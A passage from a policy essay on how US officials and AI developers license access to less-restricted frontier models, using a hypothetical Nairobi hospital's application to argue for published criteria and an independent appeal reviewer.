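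The Pentagon listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a public quarrel, and a department that could refuse the company a licence could do it more harm. The risk of abuse depends heavily on who runs the licensing office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for devoting a single line to the official in charge, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. A fixed term and Senate confirmation would give some protection, as would a duty to publish reasons, which a judge could then compare with the evidence. The existing arrangement has none of these protections, and officials used it to remove a model from the market for 18 days.

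The worry that published thresholds will help attackers is justified for benchmark questions and the signs a classifier detects, but not for access criteria. A bank can tell everyone that it requires a passport, because knowing this doesn't make a passport easier to forge.

### A hospital applies for restricted cyber access

Suppose the security team at a public hospital in Nairobi looks after an old patient-record system whose supplier has gone out of business. An ordinary AI model finds what may be a serious flaw but won't write a program to prove it. The team wants proof because the repair would take the system offline for a day and disrupt the wards. The team therefore applies to an American developer for a model with fewer cyber restrictions.

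At present, the hospital team describes itself and its work without knowing what the developer is looking for. The developer may consult US officials, who may object because of security, limited computing power or a preference for American organisations. Six weeks later, the hospital receives a refusal with no explanation, so it can't tell whether to improve its security, wait for a wider launch or give up. Kenya's membership of the International Network doesn't help, and an American court probably wouldn't either, so the team's most practical option may be to download a Chinese model.

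Suppose the developer and the government have published their criteria. An applicant must run an essential service, test only systems it owns, keep the model on a secure network and log every use. It gets a decision with written reasons within 15 working days and can appeal to a reviewer who works for neither the developer nor the agency that objected.

The hospital's first application fails because it doesn't keep proper logs. It fixes this in three weeks and applies again. This time a US agency objects, citing secret intelligence about a contractor that maintains the hospital's network. A reviewer with a security clearance examines the intelligence and tells the hospital only that the concern is about a supplier, not its own staff. Britain has similarly used security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, since the 1990s to challenge secret evidence that the person affected can't see.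 The hospital agrees to keep its contractors away from the model, and the reviewer recommends access for 60 days.

If the reviewer had upheld the refusal instead, the hospital would still not have the model, but someone independent would have checked that the objection was about danger.

An appeal system need not cost much. If 2,000 organisations applied in a year, the developer refused 30% of them, and a fifth of those appealed, there would be 120 appeals. At two working days each, they would occupy about one full-time reviewer. Secret evidence would slow some cases, but even five reviewers would be a tiny expense for companies of this size.

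Publishing the criteria would not by itself get the hospital access, because a published rule could still admit only US organisations. The criteria would also have to cover what an applicant protects and how well it can guard the model. Officials who still wanted to count nationality against the hospital would have to give a reason that the reviewer could test.
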